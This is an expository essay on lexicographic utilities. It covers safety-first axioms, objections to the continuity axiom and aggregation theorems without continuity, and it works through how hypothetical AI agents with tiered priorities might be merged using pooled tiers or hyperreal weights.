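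In the case that interests Shakerinava and colleagues most, there are two tiers. Their "Safety First" axiom introduces one critically unsafe outcome and requires that any lottery with a positive chance of it be worse than every lottery without it. They assume that continuity holds among safe outcomes. They prove that a two-dimensional utility then represents the agent, in which each safe outcome has the vector (0, its ordinary utility) and the unsafe outcome has (−1, 0). A lottery that is safe with probability *s*, and has expected utility *v* if it is safe, gets (*s* − 1, *s*·*v*). For example, a 90% chance of safety with a utility of 10 gives (−0.1, 9). An 89% chance with a utility of 1,000 gives (−0.11, 890) and ranks lower. By the uniqueness clause, any other number could replace the 0 in the unsafe outcome's vector.

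Economists have long used this structure. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) mentions Roy's 1952 "safety-first" rule of choosing the investments least likely to fall below a disaster threshold. Blume and colleagues describe a similar model by Chipman, in which an investor minimises the probability of ruin and then, among equally safe gambles, maximises expected wealth. Chipman also considered an investor who maximises the chance of reaching a target level of wealth, and used this to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

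For events that don't end the process, the safety-first version of the recursive equation is

*u*(*e*, then *τ*) = ( *u*₁(*τ*), (1 + *u*₁(*τ*))·*r*(*e*) + *γ*(*e*)·*u*₂(*τ*) ),

where *r*(*e*) is now an ordinary number and *γ*(*e*) is a positive multiplier. The first entry passes the risk of disaster back unchanged. In the second, 1 + *u*₁(*τ*) is the probability that the future is safe, and it scales down the reward for the present step. Suppose a step pays 10, the future is 90% safe and is worth 5 if safe, and *γ* = 1. The future has the vector (−0.1, 4.5), so the whole has (−0.1, 0.9 × 10 + 4.5) = (−0.1, 13.5), and 13.5 is 90% of 15. The reward of 10 counts only if no disaster follows, because an unsafe sequence has the same utility whatever the agent earned before the disaster.

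In their illustration, an agent moves for four steps on a grid. Each move out of a green, red or blue cell carries a 0.1 chance of an unsafe event, and grey cells give rewards. From the green cell, the best policy is to go left, where the total risk is lower, even though the agent could get a high reward by going right. From the red cell, both directions are equally safe, so the agent goes right, where the reward is higher. A path that leaves coloured cells twice is safe with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and no reward could make it better than a path that leaves a coloured cell only once, which is safe with probability 0.9.

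The more common ways to handle such a problem are to subtract a penalty for risk, which amounts to a weighted sum, or to maximise reward subject to a cap on risk. In another example by Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent has to reach a target, and the shortest route crosses an unsafe region. An agent with a risk penalty or a loose enough cap takes a short cut through the region, while a lexical agent or one with a cap of zero goes around it. In the green cell, however, every move out has some risk, so a cap of zero would leave the agent with no permitted option, whereas the lexical agent would still pick the safest move.

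Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that a lexicographic process with finitely many states and actions has a fixed rule, with one action for each state, that is best from every starting point. With a cap on risk, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. They attribute this difference to the capped agent violating both independence and continuity, while the lexical agent violates only continuity. Their proof assumes that the diagonal entries of Γ are all below 1, so it doesn't directly cover the safety-first equation, which has a 1 in the top-left corner. If the number of steps is fixed, as on the grid, the agent can still find the best choices by working backwards from the last step.

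They acknowledge that goals which permit no trade-offs may be uncommon, and that an ordinary reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment. The more ambitious *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes a ranking of moral requirements for AI systems, with principles such as honesty and harmlessness above users' instructions. A robot would then refuse to fetch a coffee by car if doing so broke the rule against killing. But every drive carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that compared probabilities of death lexically would never drive if it could stay at home.

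### Is continuity a requirement of rationality?

Blume and colleagues note a suspicion that economists assume continuity more for mathematical convenience than because people behave that way. A well-known defence of the other axioms is that agents who violate them can be exploited. In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a candidate for a professorship has cyclic preferences over three job contracts. A dean charges $20 for each swap to a contract the candidate prefers. After three swaps, the candidate has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

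An agent that violates independence can also lose money needlessly. Suppose it prefers X to Y, but prefers a lottery between Y and Z to the same lottery with X in place of Y. It holds the Y–Z lottery and knows that if Y comes up, someone will offer it X in exchange for Y and it will accept. If it keeps the lottery, it therefore ends up with the X–Z lottery, which it likes less. To avoid this, it pays for a slightly worse version of the Y–Z lottery, although it could have kept the original for free by declining the later swap.

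A lexical agent like A avoids both traps. If one plan is better than another in every possible case, it also has the higher expected vector, so A will not choose the other. Because A satisfies independence, it still agrees with its plan when the time comes to carry it out. Gustafsson accepts that some agents violate continuity without being open to a sure loss. His example is an agent that ranks lotteries first by how well they avoid the worst outcome, then the next worst, and so on.

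Gustafsson's own argument for continuity uses a weaker kind of exploitation. A trader could offer A a one-in-a-billion chance of an extra reef for one unit of energy. A would accept, and would do the same for a one-in-a-trillion chance. The trader gains a unit of energy and almost certainly gives up nothing. A would also give up a unit of energy to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of losing a reef. Gustafsson suggests that a rational agent would never accept a fixed loss for a change that is arbitrarily unlikely to make any difference. He calls his argument "almost a money-pump argument" and concedes that the principle may be less plausible than the ban on sure losses.

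One could reply that the price is fair if A's preference for a reef is infinitely stronger than its preference for energy. Gustafsson answers that A would then pay any finite amount for the tiniest chance, which seems fanatical, but he grants that infinite differences in preference might justify this. He concludes that the argument is compelling for agents who have no rationally permissible infinite differences in preference. This makes it weak against A, because the dispute is about whether such differences are rationally permissible. The charge of fanaticism is more serious, but it is an objection to what A values and doesn't show that A defeats its own aims.

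Another argument for continuity is that people cross busy roads for small gains. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, reply that this shows only that taking such risks can be reasonable, while continuity would be a requirement of rationality only if refusing them were unreasonable. They also consider the objection that someone who repeatedly refuses tiny risks will miss large long-run gains that might have carried a very small total risk. They answer that a reasonable single decision can be unreasonable as a general policy. A simpler answer is that a lexical agent would also refuse the large gain at the small total risk.

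The strongest intuitions against continuity concern catastrophes. Stefánsson (2021), in *Continuity and catastrophic risk*, imagines a planner who is assured of a fantastic social outcome. The planner can accept a gamble that would add one minute of happy life for one person to that outcome, but that carries some chance of human extinction instead. Continuity requires the planner to be willing to take the gamble if the chance of extinction is small enough. Many people judge that the planner should never take it. Stefánsson notes that Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, violates continuity in this way.

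It is surprisingly hard to hold this judgment while accepting ordinary trade-offs. The philosopher Larry Temkin considered a series of incomes that starts above $1 million a year and falls by one dollar at a time to zero. At each step, it seems, a high enough chance of gaining a dollar should make up for the risk of losing one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz showed that Temkin's proof assumed a real-valued expected utility, and so assumed the continuity it was meant to establish, but they found a better one. Take five outcomes, from *a* (the best) to *e* (a disaster), and suppose for simplicity that every trade-off is a 50/50 lottery:

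1. *b* is as good as a lottery between *a* and *c*.
2. *c* is as good as a lottery between *b* and *d*.
3. *d* is as good as a lottery between *c* and *e*.
4. Replacing *d* in the second lottery with the third, and then *c* in the first lottery with the result, makes *b* as good as a lottery with a 1/8 chance of *e* and no prize better than *a*.

Someone who accepts every small trade-off must also accept a risk of disaster for a small gain. The proof uses transitivity and replaces prizes with equally good ones, which independence permits. Rejecting independence is not enough to avoid this conclusion, because Arrhenius and Rabinowicz derive it without independence by extending the small trade-offs to lotteries. Stefánsson derives a similar conclusion by assuming that a higher chance of the best outcome can always make up for replacing the other prize with the next-worse one.

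A lexical agent can respond by denying that small steps lead all the way to disaster. If reefs can only be lost whole, losing one is never a small step. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that most important goods vary continuously, and that it seems wrong for the slightest loss in the higher good to outweigh any gain in the lower one. Even if the higher good is all or nothing, its probability varies continuously, so the same objection applies to lotteries.

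Lexical values also match the intuition less well than they first appear to. Suppose A has 100 square kilometres of reef and can gamble on having 101 or none. If it compares expected reef area, it takes the gamble whenever the chance of success is above 100/101, or about 99%. A will therefore risk all its reefs for slightly more reef, even though it refuses to risk them for energy. The judgment about incomes, where the possible gain and loss are both in money, needs a different explanation.

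Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that the small trade-offs fail at the point in the series where an income stops being satisfactory. A person with a satisfactory life may reasonably refuse to risk an unsatisfactory one for a dollar. Because the boundary is vague, no particular step looks like an exception. This explanation is more convincing for a boundary like survival than for incomes, where losing one particular dollar would have to matter more than any chance of gaining another.

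Stefánsson proposes a compromise in which an agent may risk a catastrophe for a large enough improvement, but never for a marginal one. In his example there are ten outcomes, O₁ to O₁₀, and only O₁ is catastrophic. Some gamble between O₁₀ and O₁ is exactly as good as O₃, because O₁₀ is seven steps better than O₃, but no such gamble is as good as O₉, because O₁₀ is only one step better. Continuity holds among the other nine outcomes.

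This position requires the agent to give up independence, which Stefánsson rejects on other grounds. Suppose O₃ is as good as a 90% chance of O₁₀ and a 10% chance of catastrophe, and O₉ is as good as a 50/50 lottery between O₁₀ and O₃. By independence, we can replace O₃ in the second lottery with the first lottery, which makes O₉ as good as a 95% chance of O₁₀ and a 5% chance of catastrophe. The compromise was meant to rule out such gambles. Gustafsson's money pump for independence extends to violations of this sort, though with stronger assumptions. A safety-first agent keeps independence and avoids the pump, but must refuse every improvement, however large, that adds any risk of catastrophe. Stefánsson considers this too extreme.

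## What a weighted sum must give up

Agent A's preferences are coherent enough that a rival might want to merge with it, but Harsanyi's theorem does not cover the merger. The first axiom in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* is that every person, and the AI that serves them all, satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. These include continuity, which A violates. The successor might still have an ordinary real-valued utility function, perhaps with a large weight on reefs. But if even one party has lexical priorities, a successor with such a function cannot satisfy strong Pareto.

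### A contradiction in three steps

Suppose the merged agent maximises a real-valued expected utility in which each expected reef adds *a* and each expected unit of A's energy adds *d*. Its utility must have this form if it is indifferent whenever both parties are. Among options that B ranks equally, Strong Pareto requires the merged agent to share A's preferences.

1. A prefers one more unit of energy when the number of reefs stays the same. The merged agent must prefer it too, so *d* > 0.
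2. A prefers one more reef, whatever happens to its energy. If its energy changes by *t*, the merged utility changes by *a* + *d*·*t*. So *a* + *d*·*t* > 0 for every *t*, however negative.
3. But if *d* is positive, *a* + *d*·*t* is negative whenever *t* is below −*a*/*d*. No choice of *a* and *d* meets both requirements.

The designers of a real-valued successor therefore have two choices. They can keep *d* positive, but the successor will then sometimes overrule A when B is indifferent. However large *a* is, it would give up a reef if doing so supplied A with enough energy. Or they can set *d* to zero, so that the successor ignores everything below A's top tier. It then never acts against a preference that the parties share, but it is indifferent between giving A a spare unit of energy and wasting it. This also breaks strong Pareto, though less harmfully.

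The argument assumes that the options can change A's reefs and energy while leaving B indifferent, which is impossible with only P, Q and R. Among lotteries over these three, A wants the highest chance of P and then prefers Q to R, while B wants the lowest chance of P and then prefers R to Q. The two agents disagree about any two different lotteries, so strong Pareto never applies, and the merged agent could have any real-valued utility.

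Two more options are enough to restore the contradiction: R with an extra unit of energy for A, written (2,5),(2,4), and R with an extra reef, written (3,4),(2,4). Suppose a lottery yields the extra reef with probability *ε* and plain R otherwise. A prefers this lottery to the certain extra energy at every positive *ε*, while B is indifferent because it gets (2,4) in every case. The merged agent must therefore have *a*·*ε* > *d* for every positive *ε*, which is impossible if *d* is positive. Limiting the supply of energy does not remove the contradiction if probabilities can be arbitrarily small, because only one unit of energy is at stake.

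A real-valued utility would fail even if it didn't take expected values. On options that B ranks equally, strong Pareto requires the merged agent to have exactly A's preferences, and by Debreu's argument no real-valued function represents A's preferences over all lotteries on three such options. The merged agent must also violate continuity, because A does. The argument uses only B's indifference, so it also applies to a merger of a thousand agents if one is lexical and the rest are indifferent among those options.

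*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) gives some support to the idea that small violations of strong Pareto do little harm when the parties satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It shows that if a merged agent with an expected utility violates the Pareto conditions only slightly, its utility is close to a weighted sum. A's case is different because A has no scale on which the loss is small. A successor with *a* = 1,000 and *d* = 1 chooses a unit of energy over a one-in-2,000 chance of a reef, and A considers this worse than losing any amount of energy.

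### Sums without real numbers

The contradiction disappears if the merged agent may also violate continuity. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, proved a version of Harsanyi's theorem that assumes neither continuity nor completeness, whether for the parties or for the merged agent. All of them must have transitive preferences that satisfy strong independence. The merged agent must also meet four conditions:

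- **P1.** If every party is indifferent between X and Y, so is the merged agent.
- **P2.** If every party ranks X at least as high as Y, so does the merged agent.
- **P3.** If every party ranks X at least as high as Y and some party prefers X, the merged agent prefers X.
- **P4.** If one party finds X and Y incomparable, and every other party ranks X at least as high as Y, the merged agent does not rank Y at least as high as X.

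P1 prevents the merged agent from having goals of its own, such as a preference for blue buildings that neither A nor B shares. P1 still allows a merged agent that wishes one of the parties harm, but P2 rules this out. P3, strong Pareto, guarantees each party some influence, including on its lower tiers. P4 matters only when a party is undecided. If everyone else is indifferent between X and Y, P4 applies in both directions, so the merged agent must be undecided too. A and B can compare any two options, so P4 places no restriction on their merger.

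Under these conditions, the merged agent's utility is still a sum of the parties' utilities, but these utilities are members of a partially ordered vector space rather than real numbers. Vectors in such a space can be added, scaled and ranked, though some pairs may be incomparable. Adding the same vector to both members of a pair, or multiplying both by the same positive number, never changes their ranking. The real numbers are one such space, and the lexical plane is another.

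McCarthy and colleagues give an example of a person who values fame, love and money. The vector (⅔*x* + ⅓*y*, ⅓*x* + ⅔*y*, *z*) represents *x* units of fame, *y* of love and *z* of money. The person ranks one bundle at least as high as another if neither of its first two numbers is lower and, when both are equal, its third is not lower either, so money only breaks ties. One unit of fame gives (⅔, ⅓, 0) and one unit of love gives (⅓, ⅔, 0), so the person can't compare them. Two units of fame give (4/3, ⅔, 0), which beats one unit of love. These preferences violate completeness and continuity, but the theorem covers them.

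In general, we can picture each utility as a table of real numbers. One table ranks at least as high as another if it does so in every row, where rows are compared lexically. A's table has a single row, (reefs, energy). Harsanyi's theorem covers the case where every table has one row and one column.

The proof requires only basic linear algebra. We can describe a move from one option to another by the change it makes to each party's utility. By P1, a move that changes nobody's utility leaves the merged agent indifferent. Together with independence, this implies that the merged agent judges a move only by those changes. The moves it accepts, meaning those it does not consider a loss, form a cone, as the moves that A welcomed did in the proof of Hausner's theorem. P2 lets us add to the cone every change that no party would consider a loss, even if no available move produces it. We then treat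 any change that the merged agent accepts in both directions as zero and rank what remains by the cone. The result is the partially ordered vector space, and the merged utility is the sum of the parties' contributions in it.

What replaces Harsanyi's weight is a rule for carrying each party's utility into the common space. For two agents with ordinary utilities, this rule is multiplication by a positive number. If A has the utility (reefs, energy) and the common space is the lexical plane, the rule takes the form

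(reefs, energy) → (*α*·reefs, *d*·energy + *k*·reefs),

where *α* and *d* are positive and *k* is any number. By Hausner's uniqueness clause, these are exactly the transformations that leave A's preferences unchanged. So the parties can still add their values, but no single real number gives the exchange rate between them.

The theorem determines much less about the merged agent's behaviour than Harsanyi's does. An agent meets all four conditions if it ranks X above Y only when strong Pareto requires it, and otherwise finds them incomparable unless both parties are indifferent. Its utility is a sum in a space that keeps A's vector and B's vector side by side, and it finds P, Q and R incomparable. An agent that consults all of A's list before B's also meets the conditions. The theorem therefore guarantees neither completeness nor a fair balance of influence.

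McCarthy and colleagues prove more by making a stronger assumption about the menu. They assume that for any combination of changes in the parties' utilities, some pair of options produces those changes, at least up to a common scale. Then any utility function that represents the merged agent by expected values is a sum of this kind plus a constant, and the rules that carry the parties' utilities into it are unique. This can fail on a poorer menu, as they show using two parties whose preferences are exact opposites. These parties never agree on anything, so a merged agent that finds all distinct options incomparable meets all four conditions. A and B have exactly opposite preferences when the menu contains only lotteries over P, Q and R.

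The theorem followed several partial results. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) dropped completeness but kept continuity in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, and represented each undecided party by a set of ordinary utility functions. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) dropped both axioms in *Aggregation for general populations without continuity or completeness*, but in general they obtained a plain sum only when each party could compare all options. They later added P4, which extends the sum to undecided parties. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) considers the same kind of undecided parties as Danan and colleagues, and characterises ways of combining their preferences that respect some kinds of unanimity the earlier rules could miss. The 2017 result is enough for A and B, who are never undecided.

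All of these results assume that the parties agree on the probabilities. McCarthy and colleagues note that when people differ in both beliefs and values, extensions of Harsanyi's theorem are well known to lead to impossibility results. Dai's locked-safe problem therefore remains, whether or not the parties have lexical priorities.

### Pooling

A successor with *d* = 0 wastes energy because it stops comparing options when the reefs and archives tie. The obvious fix is to let it break those ties by energy. It then ranks options first by a weighted sum of the parties' top-tier values, and breaks ties by a weighted sum of their second-tier values. Pooling here means adding values on the same tier with ordinary real weights.

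Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa (2026), in *Lexitarian Population Ethics*, recommend a rule of this kind for public policy. A planner has several utility functions in order of priority, adds up each one across the population, and compares the totals lexically. If health and nutrition come first and self-expression second, medicine for the sick can justify less food for others, but art classes cannot. To test whether education belongs on the same tier as food, they suggest asking whether there is a number *n* such that depriving *n* children of education is worse than leaving one child hungry.

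By the same test, pooling puts reefs and archives on one tier of the merged agent's values. The merged agent will sacrifice a reef for enough archives, although A would never do so. A has to accept something similar in an ordinary merger, where a large enough gain for B outweighs A's goals. Pooling does preserve A's refusal to trade reefs for energy.

If the merged agent has exactly two tiers, it has no alternative to pooling the top tiers. Let its top-tier value be

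*m*₁ = *α*·reefs + *δ*·(A's energy) + *β*·archives + *φ*·(B's energy).

We again compare only options that B ranks equally. An extra unit of energy for A must not lower *m*₁, so *δ* is not negative. If *δ* were positive, an extra unit of energy would add more to *m*₁ than a small enough chance of an extra reef, but A prefers the chance of the reef. So *δ* = 0, and by the same argument *φ* = 0.

An extra reef must not lower *m*₁ either, so *α* is not negative. If *α* were zero, *m*₁ would ignore A completely. The second tier alone would then have to represent A's preferences, which no real-valued utility can do. So *α* is positive, and so is *β*. The top tier is a weighted sum of reefs and archives and contains nothing else. The second tier must give positive weight to each agent's energy, and it may also include any multiples of reefs and archives. (The proof assumes strong Pareto, indifference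 whenever both parties are indifferent, and the rich menu described above. A merged agent with three or more tiers has other possibilities.)

The table below gives the pooled values of the three options with equal weights. The last two columns show the effect of two seemingly minor changes.

| Option | Reefs + archives | Total energy | Top tier if A's weight is 1.01 | Second tier if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
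| P | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 4.03 | 30 + 5 = 35 |
| Q | 2 + 2 = 4 | 9 + 0 = 9 | 4.02 | 29 + 0 = 29 |
| R | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4.02 | 24 + 4 = 28 |

All three options tie at 4 on the top tier, and Q wins on the second tier with 9 units of energy. If A's weight on the top tier rises to 1.01, P wins on that tier alone, and energy is not considered. If the weight falls to 0.99, P falls behind on the top tier, and Q still beats R.

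The weights on energy matter too. If the top tier ties and B's energy has weight 1, Q wins when A's energy has a weight above 0.8, R wins when it is between 0.25 and 0.8, and P wins when it is below 0.25. The top tier happens to be exactly balanced in this example. Any merger depends on its weights in some way, but the parties would at least know what they were bargaining over.

The last column is more troubling, because the merged agent's choice changes even though both parties' preferences and the weights stay the same. A's preferences are the same whether we write its vector as (reefs, energy) or as (reefs, energy + *k* × reefs). But with the second form, the pooled second tier becomes 5 + 3*k* for P, 9 + 2*k* for Q and 8 + 2*k* for R, so P wins when *k* is above 4.

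This happens because pooling creates ties that A does not have. P and Q tie on the merged top tier but not on A's, since P has one more reef. The merged agent therefore compares A's second-tier numbers for P and Q, which A never has to do. In effect, *k* adjusts the weight on reefs by an infinitesimal amount, which matters only when the top tier ties.

A could exploit this by reporting a large *k*. B could respond by adding *k*′ × archives to its energy, and P would then win only if *k* − *k*′ were above 4. With *k* = *k*′ = 10, Q wins again, by 49 to P's 45. Rusonik and colleagues describe a similar "arms race" in ordinary weighted sums, where each person gains by multiplying their utility by a larger constant. A lexical agent can do this on each tier and can also add multiples of higher tiers to lower ones. An agent with two tiers can choose one such multiple, an agent with three can choose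 three, and an agent with four can choose six.

A familiar way to stop the inflation of weights is to rescale every utility to run from 0 to 1, a proposal Rusonik and colleagues attribute to Dhillon and Mertens (1999). Applied to each tier separately, rescaling leaves the top tier tied, since every option scores 1 there. On the second tier, A's original numbers of 0, 9 and 4 for P, Q and R become 0, 1 and 4/9, and B's become 1, 0 and 4/5. The sums are 1 for P, 1 for Q and about 1.24 for R, so R wins. With *k* = 10, A's numbers would instead become 1 for P, 5/6 for Q and 0 for R, and P would win with a total of 2. Rescaling fails because the range of A's second tier depends on P's number, which is arbitrary.

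The parties could instead agree on what each tier contains. Rusonik and colleagues assign every "position" a person can occupy, such as having enough food, to a single tier. A position then adds nothing to the totals on other tiers, so *k* is zero. The planner's preferences then determine the values on each tier up to a positive multiple. Their rule still depends on how the planner describes the positions. If one position is "well fed, with space travel" and another is "well fed, without space travel", both belong on the tier for food, and enough space trips for well-fed people can outweigh one person's hunger. If food and space travel are separate positions, no number of trips can outweigh that hunger.

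The value of *k* is a term of A and B's agreement, like the weights. Zero seems natural because their second tiers are physical supplies of energy, but A would do better in this example with a different value. If the top-tier weights are equal, a two-tier merger of A and B still needs two more numbers: the relative weight of their energy supplies and the difference between *k* and *k*′. An ordinary merger of two agents needs only one number in total.

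Comparisons between the parties could supply the missing numbers. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2020) starts with a single ranking of everyone's prospects, which can show, for example, whether one person in one situation is better off than another person in a different one. Any such ranking determines a unique social ranking that satisfies three fairly weak axioms related to Pareto and impartiality. If the original ranking satisfies strong independence, the social ranking compares expected total utility, using vectors instead of real numbers where necessary. For A and B, someone would have to judge whether A with three reefs and no energy is better off than B with three archives and two units of energy. Enough such judgments would determine both *k* and the weights. This is more plausible for a government with views about its citizens' needs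 than for rival AIs with no common standard of welfare.

How often *k* matters depends on how often the pooled top tier ties. If A's weight were √2 and B's were 1, no number of reefs would have the same weighted value as any number of archives, so two certain outcomes would tie only if they had the same number of each. Lotteries could still tie in other ways, because expected numbers of reefs and archives can take any value. Rusonik and colleagues accept that exact equality on the higher tiers is unlikely in practice, but reply that governments can measure basic needs only roughly, so a small grant to an opera may make no noticeable difference to those needs. That reply would not apply to an AI that compared exact expected values, and its second tier might hardly ever affect a choice.

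### An agent with only one scale

A third agent, C, joins A and B with an ordinary real-valued utility that has no tiers. C wants a telescope, which only P provides, so its utility is 1 for P and 0 for Q and R. The merged agent has two tiers, and with A and B pooled at equal weights and *k* = 0, the result depends on which tier C's utility is added to.

On the top tier, P's total is 4 plus C's weight, while Q and R each have 4, so P wins with any positive weight for C. On the second tier, P's total is 5 plus C's weight, and Q has 9, so P wins only if C's weight is above 4.

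The agents' preferences don't determine which tier is correct. Strong Pareto requires only that the merged agent prefer the telescope when A and B are indifferent, which it does in both cases. The proof that reefs and archives must be on the top tier relies on the fact that a single real-valued utility cannot represent a lexical agent, so it does not apply to C, whose preferences fit on either tier.

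The choice of tier for C has large consequences outside this example. If C is on the top tier with a weight of 0.01, 101 telescopes outweigh a reef, whereas if C is on the second tier, no number of telescopes outweighs even a tiny chance of a reef. Enough telescopes can outweigh a reef at any positive top-tier weight, however small, so the change between the two cases is abrupt. The parties would have to bargain over C's tier as well as its weight, and they would not divide neatly into lexical and ordinary agents. Here A would support C's claim to the top tier, because P is A's favourite option, and B would oppose it.

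Rusonik and colleagues remark in a footnote that it isn't obvious how to combine lexical preferences when people have different numbers of tiers. Their example of a believer and an atheist, which they use to criticise rescaling, also shows why the choice matters. The believer's utility runs from hell to heaven, and the atheist's runs from the worst to the best of earthly life. If both scales run from 0 to 1, earthly goods count for much more when they go to the atheist, and the believer loses them for having faith. Putting C's telescope on the same tier as A's reefs has a similar effect. C's only concern competes with A's highest, while A's need for energy has to wait. If C's telescope goes on the second tier instead, everything C cares about has to wait for A's and B's top priorities.

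Reserving the top tier for agents with lexical priorities, on the grounds that only they treat something as overriding, would let C qualify through a trivial tie-breaker. Suppose C came to prefer a white telescope to a grey one when the number of telescopes is the same. C would then be lexical, and by the proof above, its telescopes would have to go on the top tier of a two-tier successor, beside the reefs and archives. A three-tier successor could avoid this by pooling telescopes with energy on the second tier and putting paint colour on the third.

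## Infinite and infinitesimal weights

The pooled successor compares its tiers one at a time. A designer could instead give it a single utility, as in Harsanyi's theorem, by weighting the lower tier infinitesimally. A's utility would then be reefs + ε × energy, where ε is positive but smaller than every positive real number. No real number meets this condition, but larger number systems contain many numbers that do, and in these systems a merger can again maximise a weighted sum.

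### Numbers smaller than every positive real

Hyperreal numbers extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitesimal quantities. One way to build them starts with infinite sequences of reals. The sequence 2, 2, 2, … represents the real number 2, and 1, 1/2, 1/3, … represents an infinitesimal, ε. Sequences add and multiply term by term, and one is larger than another if its terms are larger from some point on. So ε is smaller than 0.01, because every term after the hundredth is smaller than 0.01, and the same reasoning applies to any other positive real. Its reciprocal, 1, 2, 3, …, is larger than every real.

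This rule leaves some pairs unranked. Neither 0, 1, 0, 1, … nor 1, 0, 1, 0, … stays ahead of the other, and their product is zero although neither sequence is zero. The hyperreals remove such cases by fixing in advance, for every set of positions, whether that set or the remaining positions decide a comparison. Mathematicians prove that this can be done consistently by using the Axiom of Choice, which guarantees that certain selections exist even when no rule describes them. Rizza points out that most results about lexical utilities do not need this step, because the plain sequences already include ε.

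Polynomials in ε, such as 2 + 9ε or 4 − 3ε + ε², are simpler still. We can add them, and we rank two of them by the first coefficient that differs, starting with the constant term. This is a lexical comparison of their coefficients. Unlike plain lists, polynomials can also be multiplied, so a party's weight can itself be a polynomial such as 1 − 3ε or ε².

For A, the utilities of P, Q and R are 3, 2 + 9ε and 2 + 4ε. For B, they are 1 + 5ε, 2 and 2 + 4ε. These utilities rank the three options correctly for both A and B, and A's utility function also ranks any other options correctly. If X has more reefs than Y, the difference in reefs is a positive real number, which is larger than ε times any finite difference in energy. If X and Y have the same number of reefs, the one with more energy has the higher utility because ε is positive. The same argument covers lotteries, since A's expected utility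 is expected reefs + ε × expected energy.

The sequences also show how ε relates to a heavy weight. The *n*-th term of A's utility is reefs + energy/*n*, which ranks options the same way as *n* × reefs + energy. So A's infinitesimal utility ranks X above Y exactly when every large enough finite weight does. How large the weight must be depends on X and Y, which is why no single finite weight works for every pair.

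If probabilities can also be infinitesimal, A satisfies continuity. A gamble that yields P with probability *p* and R otherwise has the same utility as Q when *p* = 5ε/(1 − 4ε), which is slightly more than 5ε. Every real probability is either zero or far larger than this, so no real probability makes A indifferent between the gamble and Q.

Dividing A's utility by ε gives ω × reefs + energy, where ω = 1/ε is the infinite value of each reef. This changes none of A's choices. Using ω avoids the collapse that Hájek found in Pascal's wager, because 3ω is more than 2ω and half of ω is less than ω. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) also uses hyperreal values, to compare options whose expected values are infinite.

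### Many utilities for one agent

Debreu's lexical plane has no real-valued utility function, but Rizza proves that it has uncountably many hyperreal ones, each of the form *x* + ε*y* with a different positive infinitesimal ε. These utilities exist because the hyperreals infinitely close to any one real include a full copy of the real line. With three tiers the utility is *r* + ε*s* + ε²*t*, and each further tier adds a higher power of ε. The same method converts any utility with values in a lexically ordered space of real vectors into uncountably many hyperreal utilities. Skala had earlier proved that every complete, transitive ranking has a utility in a specially constructed extension of the reals. Rizza's formulas work in any extension that contains infinitesimals and obeys the same laws as the reals.

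For a single agent, the choice among these utilities makes no difference. Fiaschi and Cococcioni (2021), in *A Non-Archimedean Interior Point Method for Solving Lexicographic Multi-Objective Quadratic Programming Problems*, prove that a weighted sum has the same best options as the lexical order whenever each weight is infinitesimal relative to the one before. *Informed deep hierarchical classification* (2024) uses the same result for neural networks that sort items into nested categories.

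In a merger, the choice of infinitesimal does matter. The table shows the sum of both agents' utilities when B's utility is archives + ε × energy, for each of three infinitesimal weights on energy in A's utility.

| Weight on A's energy | P | Q | R | Successor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 4 + 5ε | 4 + 9ε | 4 + 8ε | Q |
| ε/2 | 4 + 5ε | 4 + 4.5ε | 4 + 6ε | R |
| ε² | 4 + 5ε | 4 + 9ε² | 4 + 4ε + 4ε² | P |

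A has the same preferences in every row, yet each of the three options wins once. The first two rows differ only in the arbitrary unit for A's energy. In the last row, A's energy counts for infinitely less than B's, so the successor has three tiers and considers A's energy only when options tie on everything else. The parties to an ordinary merger also have to agree on units, but there the ratio between any two units is always a real number.

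### Infinitesimal changes of weight

Suppose the parties agree to use the same ε. With equal weights, the successor chooses Q. If B's weight is 1 − *k*ε instead of 1, the totals are

P: 4 + (5 − *k*)ε − 5*k*ε²

Q: 4 + (9 − 2*k*)ε

R: 4 + (8 − 2*k*)ε − 4*k*ε².

P wins when *k* is greater than 4. (At exactly 4, P and Q tie on the ε term, and Q wins on the ε² term.) So weights of 1 and 1 − 5ε lead to a different choice from weights of 1 and 1, although the two second weights differ by less than any positive real number.

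This *k* has the same effect as the one in Hausner's uniqueness clause, which lets an agent's lower tier absorb multiples of its higher tier. If we multiply archives + ε × energy by 1 − *k*ε, we get

archives + ε × (energy − *k* × archives) − *k*ε² × energy.

B's archives now appear on the second tier, with a negative sign. P wins here when the successor subtracts more than four times B's archives from B's second tier. In the pooled merger, P won when A added more than four times its reefs to A's second tier. When the top tier ties, both changes favour the option with more reefs and fewer archives.

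### From weights to priority lists

B's whole weight can also be infinitesimal. If it is δ, the successor maximises

reefs + ε × A's energy + δ × archives + δε × B's energy.

Reefs now come first, so the successor chooses P. The order of the other tiers depends on the ratio δ/ε, which can be infinite, infinitesimal, or close to some positive real number *c*. For example, options X and Y have the same number of reefs and give B no energy. X gives A nine units of energy and keeps one archive, while Y gives A four units and keeps two archives.

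| B's weight δ | The successor's tiers, in order | Choice between X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| √ε, infinitely larger than ε | reefs; archives; A's energy; B's energy | Y |
| *c* × ε | reefs; A's energy + *c* × archives; B's energy | X if *c* is below 5, Y if above |
| ε², infinitely smaller than ε | reefs; A's energy; archives; B's energy | X |

When δ = ε, A's second priority and B's first are in the same tier, and one archive counts as much as one unit of A's energy. The successor will then give up an archive for enough of A's energy, but not for any amount of B's energy.

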